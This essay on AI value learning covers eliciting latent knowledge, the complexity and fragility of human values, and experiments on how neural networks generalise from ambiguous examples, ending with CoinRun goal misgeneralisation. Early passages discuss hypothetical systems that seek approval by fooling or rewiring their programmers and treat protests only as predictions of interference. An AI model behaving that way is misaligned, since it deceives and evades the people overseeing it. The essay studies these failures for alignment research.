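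Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, and they say it is not obvious which reporter training would produce. They even think direct translation may be the most natural way to answer, since the predictor has already done most of the necessary computation. So the approval hypothesis is a serious candidate, but this thought experiment doesn't show that it is the likely result.

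If a system learned to pursue approval, it could get that approval by fooling or altering the person who gives it. Yudkowsky considered a safeguard that tells a system to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code and warned that rewiring their brains might satisfy them more than any change to the code. Loosemore (2014) quotes this passage in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* and asks why a system that must check with its programmers before acting would rewire their brains before checking.

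If a system is designed to maximise its programmers' approval, changing the programmers is one more way to raise it. If the system may not act at all until the programmers, as they now are, have agreed, then rewiring them breaks the rule. The second design is safer, but someone still has to specify what counts as acting and what counts as agreement, or the system has to learn it.

Loosemore's larger objection is that an intelligent system would know that its own reasoning is fallible. If its programmers protested that a plan was monstrous, it would take the protest as evidence of an error, perhaps in its goals. He also thinks that a system whose motives come from many weak constraints acting together, as he believes human motives do, would be much less likely to carry a single badly specified goal to an extreme. The first point assumes that the system is trying to do what its programmers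 intended and treats its learned rule as a guess at their intentions. If it is simply pursuing the rule, it would learn from the protest that the programmers disagree, but might use this only to predict whether they will interfere.

### Language models and the molecular face

When asked whether a galaxy full of molecular smiley faces would be a good outcome, a current language model will answer no. Hibbard therefore looks right on the question as he framed it, which was whether an intelligent system would be fooled by tiny pictures.

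The enormous number of concepts that fit a set of examples doesn't show that a learner will pick a bad one, because a learner with a good inductive bias can ignore nearly all of them. This is awkward for part of Yudkowsky's case in *Magical Categories*, where he says that the real problem is communication, because no training data can fully convey the boundary of a category such as "good". He also mocks the idea of making a chess player by training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of moves, but strong chess programs now rely on neural networks, usually combined with search.

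The rules of chess determine who has won, even after a sequence of moves that no human would have thought of, so a program can play millions of games against itself and get a correct label for each. With values, by contrast, only people can label a strange new outcome, and they may not understand it.

The molecular face is also a poor test now, because people have discussed it online since 2006 and a model trained on that text may have learned the accepted answer. Success on unfamiliar cases of the same kind would be better evidence, but it would still show only that the model can recognise what people value, not that a system pursues it.

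A system could know exactly what its trainers meant and still pursue some other rule that fitted their labels. Humans show a similar gap between understanding and motivation. As Soares points out, people can learn that sexual pleasure evolved because it led to reproduction without concluding that contraceptives are abhorrent. They keep their desires even though they understand the process that produced them.

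Optimists can accept this. Their best argument is that a model trained on a large body of human writing has already met many smiles without happiness, in descriptions of dolls, actors, forced smiles and people on drugs. It already has a concept close to what people mean by "good", and a short word for it, so a few labelled examples of value only have to select that concept. A preference for short rules would then favour the intended value, because the model can encode it in fewer bits than "human-shaped things that look happy". If engineers use such a model to score outcomes for an optimiser, molecular faces get a low score and the optimiser doesn't produce them.

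Someone who accepts all of this can still worry that the model will learn to pursue approval instead of what people really value. The same body of writing also gives the model an excellent concept of what people would approve of, with an equally short description, and the labels fit both concepts. A system pursuing approval would condemn the molecular faces as firmly as one pursuing what people really value, because people approve of condemning them, so the correct answer can't distinguish between the two. Evidence that could distinguish them has to come from cases in which people would be fooled and someone else knows the truth, as with the operator of the SmartVault.

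Search also remains a problem when a language model is the judge. The optimiser may look through millions of outcomes, and the judge has to be right about the ones that score highest. People choose their test questions from outcomes they can already imagine, but some of the highest-scoring outcomes may raise questions that people have never had to settle. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support became the subject of a long legal dispute. Labelled pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not have taught a machine whether switching off her life support was murder, however many pictures there were and however good the labels. No one in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that divide people about it had no effect on the labels. Modern training text includes the arguments about Schiavo, but it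 can't include the ones that people will have about technologies that don't yet exist.

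## Whether human values follow short rules

Whether it is safe to prefer short rules depends on how long the intended rule is. In the number example, a simplest-rule learner does well if the person meant "all odd numbers" and badly if they meant the primes from 3 to 19. The designer of a value learner therefore needs some idea of whether human values follow short rules.

### The case for complexity

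Yudkowsky thinks the rule for human values is very long. His paper *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) recommends detailed learning from human values and rejects the common suggestion that a simple design would make a superintelligent system turn out well. Arbital's *Complexity of value* splits Yudkowsky's view into three claims. The first is that human values consist of many independent facts that no simple rule generates. The second is that attempts to compress them into one principle fail, as when Jeremy Bentham tried to reduce all value to pleasure. The third is that value is fragile, so a system with a nearly complete specification may achieve almost none of it.

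For the first claim, Arbital cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, which includes knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Some of these look reducible to others. In ordinary life, for example, freedom and happiness go together because freedom tends to make people happier, so a weak system that maximises happiness may well promote freedom. But a powerful one could get far more happiness from a large number of brains set to maximum pleasure, and it would then have no reason to promote freedom.

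Arbital argues against compression by counting. There are far fewer short descriptions than long strings, so hardly any string of 1,000 bytes has a description of 990 bytes or less. Arbital puts the share at under 1 in 1,024, but it is far smaller, below 1 in 10^23. This would settle the matter if human values were a random string. But a century of planetary positions also fills many pages, yet follows from a few short laws, and counting can't show in advance which other things follow from short rules.

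The comparison with factual reasoning is more persuasive. People evolved to answer questions such as where to find fruit, but they could later work out general relativity because the same few principles of evidence apply to both. If values had a core like that, a system trained on a small but varied set of moral problems would cope with very different ones. According to Arbital, values have no such core. Proposed cores have a poor record. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, a forum post, argues that complete theories such as hedonic utilitarianism ignore vast parts of what people value, while the careful work on trolley problems covers only a tiny part.

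Fragility is the most disputable of the three claims. Arbital gives the example of a system that has only 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness. The system might achieve none of the value instead of 95 per cent, for example because the missing bytes specified that somebody has to be conscious to enjoy the happy life. The result depends on how the parts of value combine. If a future's value is the sum of ten equal parts, losing one removes a tenth of the value, but if it is the product of the ten, losing one removes all of it. Consciousness does seem to multiply the other parts, but a good reputation probably doesn't.

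Leaving out one value entirely can also do more harm than getting every value slightly wrong. A system that weights beauty 5 per cent too low may do little harm, but one that gives it no weight has no reason to preserve any beauty. Ambiguous training data tend to cause this kind of omission, because a simplest-rule learner drops any condition that never affected the labels.

*Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* argues that complex values need not produce a complicated future. If the right future is simple, a short rule might pick it out even though the rule misdescribes the values. But someone would have to know which simple future is right before trusting the rule.

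### Short for a learner that knows about people

Arbital's claim concerns a system that has to do the right thing without any further information from humans. But if a learner already has a detailed model M of people, the length of the shortest description of human values V given that model, K(V | M), can be small even when the length without it, K(V), is enormous. Yudkowsky's claim allows for this. In a note added in May 2024 to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, he explained that the complexity matters for what a superintelligence has to want, and that he was not claiming it would be unable to understand human values.

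John Wentworth argues in *Alignment By Default* that K(V | M) may well be small for ordinary neural networks. Networks trained only to predict their data often represent trees simply, with a single neuron or a particular pattern across a few of them. By contrast, a simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all the information about the trees, but no part of it is marked "tree", and finding the trees in it would take a lot more work.

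Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information relevant to distant things and drops the rest. The exact position of each cell in a tree makes no detectable difference a hundred metres away, because random disturbances in between obscure it. Any system with limited capacity has good reason to use the summary, because it can't track every molecule. This is the natural abstraction hypothesis, and it implies that a complicated thing can have a simple representation. Trees are a messy product of evolution, just as human values are, so the messiness of values doesn't show that they will be hard to find inside a network.

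Wentworth gave about a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple representation of human values. If they do, a second stage of training on human feedback could select that representation, but he put the chance of this working at only 10 to 20 per cent. Multiplying the two gives 7 to 14 per cent, consistent with his overall estimate of about 10 per cent.

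The second stage is so doubtful because feedback is only a proxy for values. The feedback has to be good enough to distinguish human values from the network's other concepts, but noisy enough that the network doesn't instead learn to predict how people produce the feedback. Wentworth concedes that there may be no level of quality that meets both conditions.

Values are a property of people, and Wentworth compared them to the branching pattern of a tree. He later said that he had explained this badly in the post, and that his claim was about the things people care about. He thought it very likely that those things are natural abstractions, and left open whether "human values" is one too. If only the things people care about are natural abstractions, a value learner would still have short words for friends, forests and pain, as if "prime" took 3 bits instead of 8, but it would have to find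 out how people weigh them.

### Telling values from mistakes

A simplest-rule learner could not infer what people want even if it knew everything they do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by two parts. The reward function R assigns a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the person wants it. The planner p, which contains all the person's skill, biases and confusion, turns a reward function into behaviour. A pair (p, R) fits if p(R) = π, where the policy π is what the person does in every situation.

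A task for young children shows how several pairs can fit. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, describes a test in which a child points at one of two trays, holding five treats and two treats, and receives the tray they did *not* point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats, even though they understand the rule. Here are four explanations:

| What the child wants | How the child chooses |
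|---|---|
| Two treats rather than five | Perfectly |
| Nothing at all | Points at the bigger tray regardless |
| Five treats rather than two | Always takes the worst option |
| Five treats rather than two | Sensibly, but can't resist pointing at the bigger tray |

All four explanations predict the same behaviour on every trial, so repeating the test doesn't help to tell them apart. An adult would accept only the last. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

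A preference for simplicity favours the silly explanations instead of ruling them out. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the person's whole policy, because applying p to R produces that policy. The first three explanations, extended to everything the person does, contain the policy and very little else. For example, "wants nothing and behaves like this" is the policy plus a reward of zero. Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate and prove that, in any reasonable description language, they are among the shortest that fit.

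The sensible pair needs extra information about where the person goes wrong, including how strong each bias is. For example, people offer more for goods after seeing an irrelevant high number, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that human judgements of what counts as a bias also vary between cultures and with the order of the questions, so the policy alone doesn't determine them. They offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, not a theorem. But simplicity fails to single out the sensible pair even if the conjecture is false. Suppose the sensible pair were the shortest way to generate the policy. A program could use it to compute the policy, then discard the reward function and put zero in its place. This would add only a few bits, so the sensible pair would be at most a few bits shorter than a pair with zero reward.

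This pair of planner and reward function also takes hardly less space to describe than its opposite, in which every reward has its sign reversed and the planner reverses the signs back before acting. Both pairs produce the same behaviour, but the second implies that the person hates everything they seemed to love. A Bayesian learner that gave the two pairs equal weight and averaged their rewards would get zero for every action. If it considers all possible reward functions, its loss under at least one of them will be at least half the worst possible loss, whatever it does.

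Labels have the same problem, because people also make mistakes when labelling. The hypothesis that an outcome is good whenever the labeller would approve of it corresponds to the first row of the table, where the chooser never makes a mistake. A similarity learner that copied approved behaviour would not have to separate values from errors, but it would copy the errors.

People routinely judge each other's wants and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs about which wants are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, and that nobody could derive these beliefs, which they call normative assumptions, from observed behaviour alone. A designer would have to supply some of them. These might be brief, such as an instruction to trust the judgements of irrationality on which people agree. A network of the kind Wentworth describes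 could presumably apply that instruction, but its simplicity bias would not supply it.

### Values that follow from other values

A system that has correctly inferred some of a person's values must still extend them to outcomes towards which the person has never shown any attitude. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalisation problem. For example, de Font-Reaulx would not like a scorpion in the bedroom, but has never had the chance to show this by running away from one. Statistics can sometimes predict such attitudes, as when Spotify predicts which unfamiliar bands a listener will enjoy, but not for outcomes that have never happened to anyone.

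People solve the problem by reasoning. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, yet is sure that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either, because it would threaten the cousin's health. Many values are instrumental in this way, meaning that people hold them for the sake of other values. The paper's formula for the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x_1) + Impact(o, x_2) + ...

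where r(o) is the value that o has in itself and each impact is the expected value that o adds by changing the chance of some other outcome x. Suppose that catching flu is worth -100 to Miriam, and that she believes a vaccine would cut her risk from 10 to 4 per cent. If the vaccination has no value in itself, it is worth 6 to her. If she were immune anyway, it would be worth nothing.

This is a good reason to think that people's particular value judgements are more orderly than they look. A few basic values and a good model of the world could generate millions of them, including judgements about new technology. De Font-Reaulx's best example is an unprecedented catastrophe. Nobody has shown an attitude to such an event, but a system could infer that people would hate it because it would damage nearly everything they are known to want.

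De Font-Reaulx goes further and rejects the claim that values are irreducibly complex, but this doesn't follow. The formula shortens the list of values a system has to learn, but it leaves the r terms unchanged and doesn't specify how many there are. De Font-Reaulx even notes that one candidate for a single basic value, the balance of pleasure and pain, has proved empirically implausible.

Arbital's example of freedom and happiness also shows why the formula is risky to apply. If someone invented a pill that prevented flu completely, the vaccine would lose its value, and Miriam wouldn't mind. A system that believed freedom mattered only because it makes people happy would likewise discard freedom once it had a better source of happiness, and many people would mind very much. The system has to know whether r is zero for freedom, but it may not be able to learn this from behaviour in a world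 where free people are usually happier. There is also a choice to make when a person's beliefs are false. De Font-Reaulx asks whether a system should help someone to smoke who would not want to if they knew the health effects, and leaves the question open.

### Reasons that change direction

So far both sides have assumed that each basic value always counts in the same direction. Moral particularists deny this. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known of them, argues that a feature can count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another. Giving someone pleasure usually counts in favour of an act, but a torturer's pleasure makes the torture worse. One can add an exception for pleasure in other people's suffering, but Dancy thinks nothing guarantees that the list of exceptions will ever be complete, and that good moral judgement doesn't depend on completing it.

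Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in 2000 with an argument about learning. People learn words like "right" from a limited number of examples, then apply them to new cases in ways that others can follow. If right acts shared no pattern that could be stated in ordinary descriptive terms, it would be a mystery how anyone managed this. So there must be such a pattern, and with it a principle of some kind.

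Particularists usually answer, drawing on John McDowell, that the pattern may be visible only to someone who already understands the point of the moral word. Sadness offers a parallel. Sotala quotes psychologists who observe that very different events can cause sadness if people appraise them as the loss of something they value. A first love and a favourite possession have little in common physically, and people would also feel sad about losing abilities that don't exist yet, if they came to have them. "Loss of something valued" is a short rule, but applying it requires understanding what people value.

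The dispute matters less for a value learner than it seems to. Jackson, Pettit and Smith show at most that there is a pattern people can learn, not that the pattern is short or that a machine with a different inductive bias would find it from the same examples. Their argument also covers only cases on which people agree, and an optimiser may reach cases far outside those.

Reversals cause trouble for similarity learners too, even though particularism might seem to favour similarity over rules because a similarity learner compares whole cases and needs no principles. For example, acts can be described by two features: whether they please the person who does them and whether they make someone suffer. A learner with Nosofsky's exemplar model stores one good example, pleasant and harmless, and one bad example, joyless and cruel. If each mismatch adds a distance of 1, a joyless cruel act has a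 positive share of 0.12. A cruel act that the torturer enjoys has a share of 0.50, because it resembles the good example in one respect. Changing the weights does not help, since any positive weight on pleasure gives the enjoyed cruel act a higher share than the joyless one.

If the similarity-based learner also stores an example of enjoyable torture, labelled bad, the shares fall to 0.09 for the joyless act and 0.21 for the enjoyable one. The learner now rejects both, but it still wrongly ranks the enjoyable act higher, and an optimiser goes by the ranking. A simplest-rule learner given the two original examples does no better if it chooses "pleasant acts are good", because that rule accepts the enjoyable torture outright. Either learner needs a feature for pleasure *in someone's suffering*, so someone must already have thought of the case where pleasure makes an act worse.

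A measure of similarity based on value instead of appearance could do this. Sotala reports that a DeepMind system that learned to play Atari games placed some screens close together in its representation when they looked different but were about equally promising, and kept some apart when they looked alike but differed in value. It could learn to do this because the game provided a score throughout. In the case of human values, that measure of similarity is what the learner is trying to acquire.

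### How people read a moral rule

Experiments on rule learning give some evidence about how people generalise from a few moral examples. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Nichols, Kumar and colleagues tried to explain why people often treat causing harm as worse than allowing it. Some psychologists attribute such distinctions to emotion and others to an inborn moral grammar. Nichols and colleagues proposed that a child could learn them rationally from limited, ambiguous evidence by using the size principle.

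*Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the paper, explains that participants saw examples of people breaking a rule and then judged other cases. If each example showed someone opening a farm gate and leaving it open, the rule could be act-based, forbidding people only to cause the gate to stand open, or it could also forbid them to walk past an open gate without shutting it. When every training example showed someone whose action caused an outcome, participants extended the rule to new acts and new outcomes, but not to people who merely failed to prevent the outcome. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that a single example was enough for this.

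Neither version of the gate rule is obviously shorter, so description length doesn't explain the result, but the number of violations each version covers might. If half of all violations of the broader rule are failures to act, each example of an act favours the narrower rule by 2 to 1, so one example is fairly weak evidence, while four favour it by 16 to 1. But if nine people walk past for every person who opens the gate, a single example favours the narrower rule by 10 to 1. Ayars and Nichols suggest that the quick inference may instead come from experience. Most rules that people learn are act-based, so they may come to expect the next one to be act-based too, and they could learn this expectation without any innate bias.

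These results are about the scope of a prohibition, which is different from a value. A participant who thinks that the passer-by broke no rule may still want the gate shut. A system that optimises outcomes would therefore be wrong about what people want if it treated everything the rule doesn't forbid as a matter of indifference to them. The participants also learned a rule that the experimenters had chosen, so their answers can't show whether human values are simple, but they do show that people can settle on a narrow reading without any example labelled "allowed".

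In *Rational rules*, Nichols later extended this approach to how people acquire a principle of liberty, roughly that whatever no rule forbids is permitted. That default works tolerably well among people, whose options are limited and familiar. It would be reckless to give a powerful optimiser the same default, since nobody has thought to forbid most of the strange outcomes it could bring about.

### Cases that the examples do not settle

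American law used to hold that a landowner controlled the space above the land to an indefinite height. This short rule fitted every case before aeroplanes, so no one had needed to decide whether the indefinite height was meant, any more than the missing upper bound in "all odd numbers". Once aeroplanes made it matter, people could consult the reasons for owning land, such as farming it or living on it undisturbed, and see that high flights hardly affected them. Sotala recounts how Congress declared the air a public highway and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946, observing that otherwise every transcontinental flight would expose the operator to countless trespass suits. A system that had learned the reasons for owning land, as de Font-Reaulx recommends, could have predicted this decision, whereas one that had learned only the rule would have banned the flights.

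Terri Schiavo's case is harder because the old reasons for calling someone alive conflict. In the ancient Greek examples, people who breathed could nearly always also wake and respond, and the dead did neither, so "breathes" and "can wake and respond" both fit all the labels. Schiavo could breathe but could not wake and respond, so the two rules classify her differently. A simplest-rule learner would apply whichever rule has the shorter code and give no sign of doubt. A similarity learner's answer would depend on how it weighted the two features, since she matched the living on one and the dead on the other.

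A Bayesian learner with equal weight on both rules would put the probability that she was alive at one half. That better reflects the doubt, but it is still misleading if the system treats the doubt as uncertainty about a fact. Examining her more closely would not settle it, because the doubt is about what the word "alive" should mean. Yudkowsky thinks that the border of such a category depends on many values, and that people sometimes have to work it out by moral argument when a new case arises. Even a perfect definition of "alive" would not have settled whether it was right to end her life support. Much of the legal dispute was about what she would have wanted, and much else was at stake for her parents and her husband.

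Reasoning from other values can at least produce this list of considerations. De Font-Reaulx mentions work by Earp and colleagues on predicting the preferences of patients who can no longer express them, which bears on one of them. But neither the labels from ancient Greece nor a general preference for short rules determines how much her wishes should count against the other considerations, and modern people who knew all the facts still disagreed. A learner that returns "alive" or "dead" has made a moral decision for the people it was supposed to learn from. It would do better to report that the examples support two readings, explain what each implies, and ask people to choose. If it has to act before they answer, keeping her on life support leaves both decisions open, though anyone convinced she would have refused it could fairly object that waiting also wrongs her.

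## How neural networks extrapolate from ambiguous examples

The argument against simplest-rule learning assumes that a learner adopts the simplest rule that fits its labels. Soares's imagined learner drops the condition about having a brain because the rule fits every label without it. Real systems that learn human values are likely to be neural networks, which have no list of rules to rank. To find out how a network has interpreted ambiguous examples, researchers test it on a case where the possible interpretations give different answers.

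### A test with three conditions

Dasgupta and colleagues designed their "dax" and "fep" test for this purpose. Colour determines the label and shape is a distraction, so the right answer for the unseen green circle is "dax". The full test has three conditions, which differ only in their training examples.

| Condition | Labelled "dax" | Labelled "fep" | Rule learner's answer | Similarity learner's answer |
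|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamond | purple circle | either | either |
| Zero-shot | green diamond | purple diamond | dax | dax |
| Partial exposure | green diamond | purple diamond, purple circle | dax | undecided |

The answer in the cue-conflict condition shows which feature the learner favours. People would probably say "fep", because they tend to name things by shape. The zero-shot condition tests whether the learner can apply colour to a shape it has never seen. Partial exposure adds the purple circle, which affects only a similarity learner.

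Two measures follow from accuracy on the unseen combination:

feature bias = cue-conflict accuracy - 0.5

exemplar bias = zero-shot accuracy - partial-exposure accuracy

A pure rule learner has an exemplar bias of 0. A similarity learner with no bias toward any feature would be 100% accurate in the zero-shot condition and 50% accurate after partial exposure, so its exemplar bias would be 0.5.

The first experiment used points in a plane, with one coordinate as the real feature and the other as the distraction. The two were equally easy to learn, so feature bias did not affect the results. Linear classifiers had an exemplar bias of zero, while Gaussian processes had a large one, which grew as the researchers made the comparisons more local. Neural networks fell between the two. A network with 16 hidden units was more similarity-based than one with 2, but a more powerful design did not increase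 this further.

Dasgupta and colleagues also gave the linear classifier an extra feature, the product of the two coordinates, and its exemplar bias rose. Adding a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero removed the bias. A designer can therefore make some learners more rule-like by penalising them for each feature they use.

### Film reviews and blond men

In the text experiment, a small network had to judge whether reviews from the film website IMDb were positive or negative. The distracting feature was whether a review contained the word "film". When the word and the verdict were confounded in training, the network mostly learned to detect the word and got only 19.7 per cent of the held-out reviews right, a feature bias of about -0.3.

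When no training review contained "film", accuracy was 84 per cent. When the word appeared only in training reviews with the opposite verdict to the held-out ones, accuracy fell to 30.1 per cent. The exemplar bias was therefore 0.54, slightly more than a similarity-based learner would show if it gave equal weight to the word and the opinion. The network probably gave the word more weight because it is much easier to detect than an opinion. The network had still learned something about opinions, because otherwise its accuracy would have been no higher than the 19.7 per cent in the cue-conflict condition.

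For images, Dasgupta and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "male", "blond hair" and "mouth open". They tested six pairs of features on networks of many sizes. Exemplar bias varied with how easy the features were to learn, but some remained after the researchers controlled for this. Network size did not affect the bias.

A network learned to recognise men from photographs that included no blond men. It later classified 60.2 per cent of blond men correctly when the training set included blond women, and 75.1 per cent when the researchers discarded those photographs. A network that learned to recognise blond hair improved from 49.8 to 68.2 per cent when they discarded the photographs of men with other hair colours. Every discarded label was correct, and the rule the network could learn from the remaining photographs also fitted the discarded ones,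 so a simplest-rule learner would have gained nothing from their removal.

The harm came from the complete absence of one combination of hair colour and sex from the training set. The correlation between the two does not explain it by itself. If half the women in a training set are blond and none of the men are, the correlation is 0.58. It is also 0.58 if 82.5 per cent of the women and 25 per cent of the men are blond, but with proportions like these the networks did about as well as in the zero-shot condition.

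A value learner's data will have many such gaps. Suppose that brain implants appear only in outcomes that people rejected for reasons unrelated to the implants. A network that generalised like these would rate a good outcome lower if it included an implant.

### Learning in the weights and from the prompt

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, can learn from examples in two ways. It can be trained on them, which adjusts its weights, or a user can include them in the prompt (the text given to the model in use), which leaves the weights unchanged. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) ran the partial-exposure test both ways and got opposite results.

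The researchers began by testing small transformers on made-up items, each a row of 64 numbers with one feature in each half. Transformers that learned the labels in their weights generalised entirely by rule in all ten training runs. To test how transformers generalise from examples in the prompt, the researchers first trained some to look up labels there, using tasks that a rule learner and a similarity learner would solve equally well. Given the partial-exposure examples in the prompt, these transformers chose the two possible labels equally often, as a similarity learner would.

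The result for weights is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiments, because the networks that sorted points and photographs also learned in their weights, yet generalised partly by similarity. The features of the points were as separate and as evenly matched as those of the made-up items, so these properties can't explain the difference. How much a network generalises by rule seems to depend on details of its design and training.

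Chan and colleagues gave a large language model with 70 billion weights a prompt stating that a red triangle is a "hib", a red square is a "hib" and a blue square is a "fep", with each statement repeated six times in shuffled order. The model then had to name a blue triangle. Colour predicts the label here, so the rule gives "fep". The researchers also tested the model without the red square, so that colour and shape predicted the label equally well, and found that it already favoured colour. With the red square included, it went by colour more often. When they relabelled the items so that shape was the predictor, it went by shape more often than it had without the red square. The model was therefore partly rule-based. A model with 7 billion weights was less so, and one with a billion generalised almost purely by similarity.

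Chan and colleagues propose that large models generalise by rule because human language is full of rule-like structure, which the models pick up. As evidence, they report that a small transformer applied rules to new prompts after they trained it on prompts that could be solved only by rule. Making the small transformers bigger without such training data did not change how they generalised.

More recent work limits this explanation. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) argues that people depart from rules in many cases when they use language, and that a language model may not need rules to generalise well. On this view, text would teach a model something looser than rule-following. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) tested people and language models on a new verb. People readily carried it over between active and passive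 sentences, even when they attached no meaning to it. The models did so only when they could draw an analogy based on meaning, which is closer to similarity-based generalisation.

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) tested networks trained to learn new rules from examples. The rules used in training produced outputs of two to eight words. The networks could learn a rule that repeats a word eight times, but not one that repeats it nine times. "Repeat the word n times" is a shorter rule than "repeat it n times, up to eight", but the networks behaved as though the limit were part of the rule.

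Chang and Bisk (2025), in *Model Successor Functions*, note a similar failure in counting, where children generalise from the first few numbers to all of them but deep learning models do not. They distinguish between the hypotheses a learner can express, those that fit the data, and those it would end up with. Training may never find a rule, even one that is short, correct and within the network's capacity.

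### Simplicity bias

So if networks do prefer simple rules, "simple" has to mean simple for the network. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, showed how extreme this preference can be. They joined handwritten digits to small photographs, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck, so either half of the picture was enough to tell the two classes apart.

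After training on 50,000 of these pictures, networks of four standard designs relied entirely on the digit. When the researchers shuffled the photographs, so that some zeros came with trucks, the networks' outputs hardly changed. When they shuffled the digits instead, accuracy fell to chance. A network trained on the photographs alone got 95.4 per cent right, so the photographs were not too difficult to learn.

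Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. When a network relies on an easy feature that works in training but fails elsewhere, like the weather in the tank story, they call it shortcut learning. Shah and colleagues add that a network with this bias remains highly confident even when several complex features contradict the simple one. People therefore can't use its confidence to tell when two readings of the examples give different answers in a new case.

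Simplicity bias can lead a network to prefer a rule that fits the data less well. In another experiment, one simple feature predicted the label 95 per cent of the time, and many complex ones predicted it perfectly. The researchers measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the classes. Networks of several sizes used only the simple feature and scored about 95 per cent on new data. They scored between 98 and 99.9 per cent on the training data, presumably because they had memorised many of the exceptions. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the networks reached 100 per cent on new data. A learner that chose the simplest rule consistent with every example would have rejected the simple feature at the first exception.

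These examples are artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that nobody had a general definition of a feature, so earlier researchers used partly synthetic data whose features were easy to define. They give a definition and show simplicity bias in networks with one hidden layer, which are much simpler than those used in practice.

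Even where a network is biased towards simplicity, that may not justify trusting what it learns. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) surveys explanations of why large networks generalise well, and finds that they all rely on the simplicity of some models among the many that fit the data perfectly. Classical theory proves that good generalisation is connected to the simplicity of a whole class of models, but no comparable proof exists for the simplicity of individual models, which the newer explanations rely on.

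### How the preferred feature changes with more data

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested whether networks choose features as the minimum description length principle would. For N training labels, the total cost of relying on a feature is

L + N × c

where L is the length of the rule in bits and c is the average number of bits that each label still needs. A simple but unreliable feature has a low L and a high c. It wins when there are few labels, and a more complex, more reliable one overtakes it later.

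As a made-up example, suppose a rule based on colour takes 200 bits to encode and one based on shape takes 2,000, but the shape rule saves 0.3 bits on every label. The learner should switch from colour to shape at 1,800/0.3 = 6,000 labels. If colour and shape agree on every training example, the shape rule saves nothing and the learner never switches.

The researchers trained networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was below or above 5, with colours that partly predicted the answer. The networks relied on colour when they had few examples and switched to shape when they had more, close to the point that the theory predicted. In a second set of tests, a pattern at the edge of each picture showed which group the picture came from, and combining this pattern with other clues predicted the label better than shape did. Here the networks used shape for a while and then switched to the pattern,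 which would fail on pictures from a new group. Across all the variations, predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

This is the best evidence that networks resemble simplest-rule learners, but it depends on how Marty and colleagues measured L. Like Yang and colleagues, they counted the extra bits a network needs while it is still learning. A feature therefore counts as simple if this kind of network learns it from few examples, whether or not a person would find it simple.

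The second set of tests supports the earlier worry that more labels could cause a system to shift from learning the intended value to modelling the labeller's predictable mistakes.

### Preferring easy features and combining them

Dasgupta and colleagues found in their experiments that networks used two features when one would have been enough, whereas Shah and colleagues found that networks used one feature when as many as 250 were available. The same network can show both behaviours, because a preference for easy features doesn't determine how many features it uses.

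Whether a network relies on one feature or uses both seems to depend on how much easier one is to learn than the other. A digit is so much easier to learn than the difference between a car and a truck that the network fits the labels before the photograph has any influence. The two coordinates of a point are equally easy to learn, and networks used both. The film reviews fall in between, where the word "film" had most of the influence on the decision and the opinion had a little. Marty and colleagues' theory assumed that the learner would drop the old feature at once at each switching point, but real networks crossed over gradually, apparently using some of each feature near that point.

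The two groups also mean different things by "simple". In the experiment with points, a line perpendicular to one axis separates the three training clusters using a single feature. A slanted line can also separate them, but it uses both features and puts the held-out cluster on the wrong side. Dasgupta and colleagues consider the first line more rule-like. By Shah and colleagues' measure, both lines are as simple as possible because each is one straight piece.

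The premise that a learner drops every condition it doesn't need is only roughly right for neural networks. They tend to leave out features that are hard to learn and may keep easy ones that are redundant. This makes little difference in Soares's example, because a smile is easy to see in a picture and the presence of a brain is not. But keeping redundant features may help against molecular smiley faces. Every smiling person in the training data is also roughly human-sized, and a network might give size some weight even though the shortest rule would omit it. This may not offer much protection, since a huge number of tiny faces could still score higher in total than a smaller number of human-sized ones.

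### The coin at the end of the level

The networks described so far only gave answers, but in reinforcement learning an agent learns to act by receiving rewards, so one that generalises wrongly from its training can pursue the wrong goal. The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a figure starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels that always had the coin at the far right, next to a wall. These levels therefore did not distinguish "get the coin" from "go to the right-hand end".

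The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, even though the training reward had been correct. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

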